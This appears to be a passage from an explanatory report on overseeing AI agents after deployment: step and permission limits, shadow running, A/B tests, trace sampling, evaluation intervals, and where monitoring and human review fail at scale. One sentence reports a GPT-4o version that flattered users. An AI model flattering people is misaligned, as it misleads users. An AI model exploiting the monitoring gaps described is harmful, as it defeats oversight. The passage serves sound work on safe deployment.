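A step limit reduces risk because errors accumulate. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and one bad step spoils the result, an agent completes 10 steps without an error about 90% of the time, but 50 steps only about 60% of the time. A person who checks the work after every 10 steps can correct it before the agent builds on it.

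The interviewed teams also limited their agents in other ways. One agent investigates faults in live systems but can only write reports for engineers. Others make changes in a closed environment, where fixed rules check the work before it reaches the live system. One agent has the same access rights as the person using it. In the survey, 52% of agents serve the company's own employees, who can often recognise a bad answer.

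Pan and colleagues use these limits to explain how agents reach production even though their makers say that reliability is the hardest problem. Most of the interviewed teams had no test set, so their agents may be reliable enough mainly because the teams gave them easy jobs and little power. If so, a good record doesn't show that such a team's agent is ready for more autonomy, because the agent built that record under the limits.

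Limits cost money too. In another of Srivastava's invented scenarios, a company uses automatic checks on a refund agent that handles 1,644 cases a day. The system is worth $2.01 million a year, but its expected loss from unsafe payments is $333,000, and the company will tolerate only $300,000. Limiting the agent to 1,400 cases a day would cut the loss to $284,000 but reduce the system's value by about $298,000. Limiting each payment to $100 would roughly halve the loss but reduce the value by about $434,000. The company could also bring the loss within its tolerance by improving the automatic checks to catch a little over 88% of unsafe attempts instead of about 85%, which might be the cheapest solution.

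Human approval of every payment can cost more than the product saves. In the same scenario, each approved refund saves $2.00 in labour, but the approval costs $1.80 and the remaining errors cost $0.30, so the company would lose $0.10 per refund at any volume.

### Watching live use

The retailer could skip the test, release the assistant for all refunds and have an expert grade 100 random payments from the first day, switching the assistant off if two or more are wrong. After grading costs, this plan is worth about $11,460 over the month, compared with $11,630 for testing the same number of cases first. The results are close because a bad version loses only about $1,170 in a day, whereas it would lose $35,000 if left running for a month.

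Monitoring can therefore replace a test if someone looks quickly, the loss is small and the team can switch the product off.

A team can learn from live requests before customers face any risk. In *shadow running*, the product receives real requests and records what it would do, while staff or an older system handles them. The shop did this for two weeks before its assistant began paying out on complaints. Srivastava points out that this reveals errors but not the product's value, because the product's decisions have no effect. It also can't show how customers would behave if they discovered which complaints the assistant pays.

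A small release shows this with limited losses. If the retailer let the assistant handle 1% of its refunds, a bad version would lose $350 in a month. But the sample would be only 500 refunds, and people who look for weaknesses might not find the assistant until it handled far more refunds.

Anthropic notes that A/B tests take days or weeks, need enough traffic and reveal little about why a result changed. They are also an expensive way to measure rare errors. To detect a rise in the error rate from 0.5% to 1%, the retailer would need about 4,700 refunds for each version. It handles that many in under a week, but grading the refunds for both versions at $5 each would cost about $47,000.

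Teams therefore tend to use A/B tests to measure things a computer can count, such as whether customers write again. These measures can mislead, as when OpenAI found that users seemed to like the version of GPT-4o that turned out to flatter them.

After release, a team can read a sample of live traces. Husain and Shankar list several ways to choose them:

- at random;
- by grouping similar traces and taking some from each group;
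- by looking at extremes, such as very long sessions;
- by letting a classifier flag likely failures;
- by following up complaints.

Later methods in the list are more efficient at finding known kinds of failure but worse at finding unknown ones. Husain and Shankar advise keeping some random traces in every batch.

Reading traces at random finds rare faults slowly. A team that reads 20 traces a week has a 65% chance, over a year, of seeing a fault that affects one request in 1,000. At 50,000 requests a month, about 600 customers would have encountered the fault by the end of that year.

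How often to take a sample depends on its cost and on how fast the product changes. Zhang and Esposito derive a simple rule for cases where each sample is large enough to measure the product well:

interval = √(2*c* / (*κq*)),

where *c* is the cost of one round of evaluation, *q* is how fast reliability drifts, and *κ* is how much a given uncertainty about reliability costs the firm. If a round costs four times as much, the firm should wait twice as long between rounds. If reliability drifts four times as fast, it should wait half as long.

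They could not calculate the best interval between evaluations for Zara because they didn't know the costs, but they estimated how long each evaluation's results stayed useful. After about five weeks without a new evaluation, the firm could no longer have told whether reliability had changed as much as it did around the largest update. The 95% range for this estimate was one to 21 weeks, so five weeks is not a rule for other products. Much of the change in reliability happened when the firm's records showed no update to the live product, so a team that evaluates only after its own updates could miss such a change.

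Zara's scores also depended on who gave them. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the agent's total improvement over five months. When the stricter reviewer joined, the raw trend flattened even though the agent was getting better. The researchers could correct for this because one reviewer had scored every batch. A small team can do the same by having one person grade part of every sample.

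A checklist alone may miss a problem that shows up in a reviewer's overall impression. When the firm tried out new versions of Zara before release, a reviewer's overall rating fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of ten, while scores on the nine detailed criteria hardly changed.

### Where monitoring comes too late

Monitoring detects errors only after they happen. With the hospital tool that drafts medication doses, the first error detected may already have killed a patient, so the hospital needs evidence that the tool is safe before relying on it. A few weeks of shadow running may not provide that evidence, because they might not include any dangerous cases.

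Monitoring also can't reverse every error it finds. Because an audit after payment comes too late to prevent a loss, Srivastava credits it only with the money the company recovers. In the scenario with 1,644 refunds a day, an audit that recovered half of the wrong payments it found would still leave an expected loss of about $1 million a year, more than three times what the company would tolerate.

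People rarely complain about some errors, such as overpayments, so monitoring complaints can miss them. Zhang and Esposito warn that only some users who encounter a failure complain, and that this share can change when different people start using the product. A fall in complaints may therefore mean that the product has improved or that its users have become less likely to report problems.

Human review can also become less effective as a product grows. Srivastava imagines reviewers who can check 600 payments a day before the money is sent and who catch 85% of the unsafe ones they see. At 300 payments a day, they check everything and stop 85% of unsafe payments. At 1,644 a day, they can check just over a third and stop 31% of the unsafe ones. A successful pilot would not have revealed this, because the reviewers had time to spare.

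The safeguard therefore needs testing at the volume it will face. If the team plants 59 unsafe payments among ordinary ones and reviewers catch them all, the team can be 95% confident that reviewers catch at least 95% of payments like those. Waiting for natural examples would take much longer. If one payment in 100 is unsafe, the team would need about 7,200 payments for a 95% chance of seeing 59 unsafe ones, and any that reviewers missed would be real losses.
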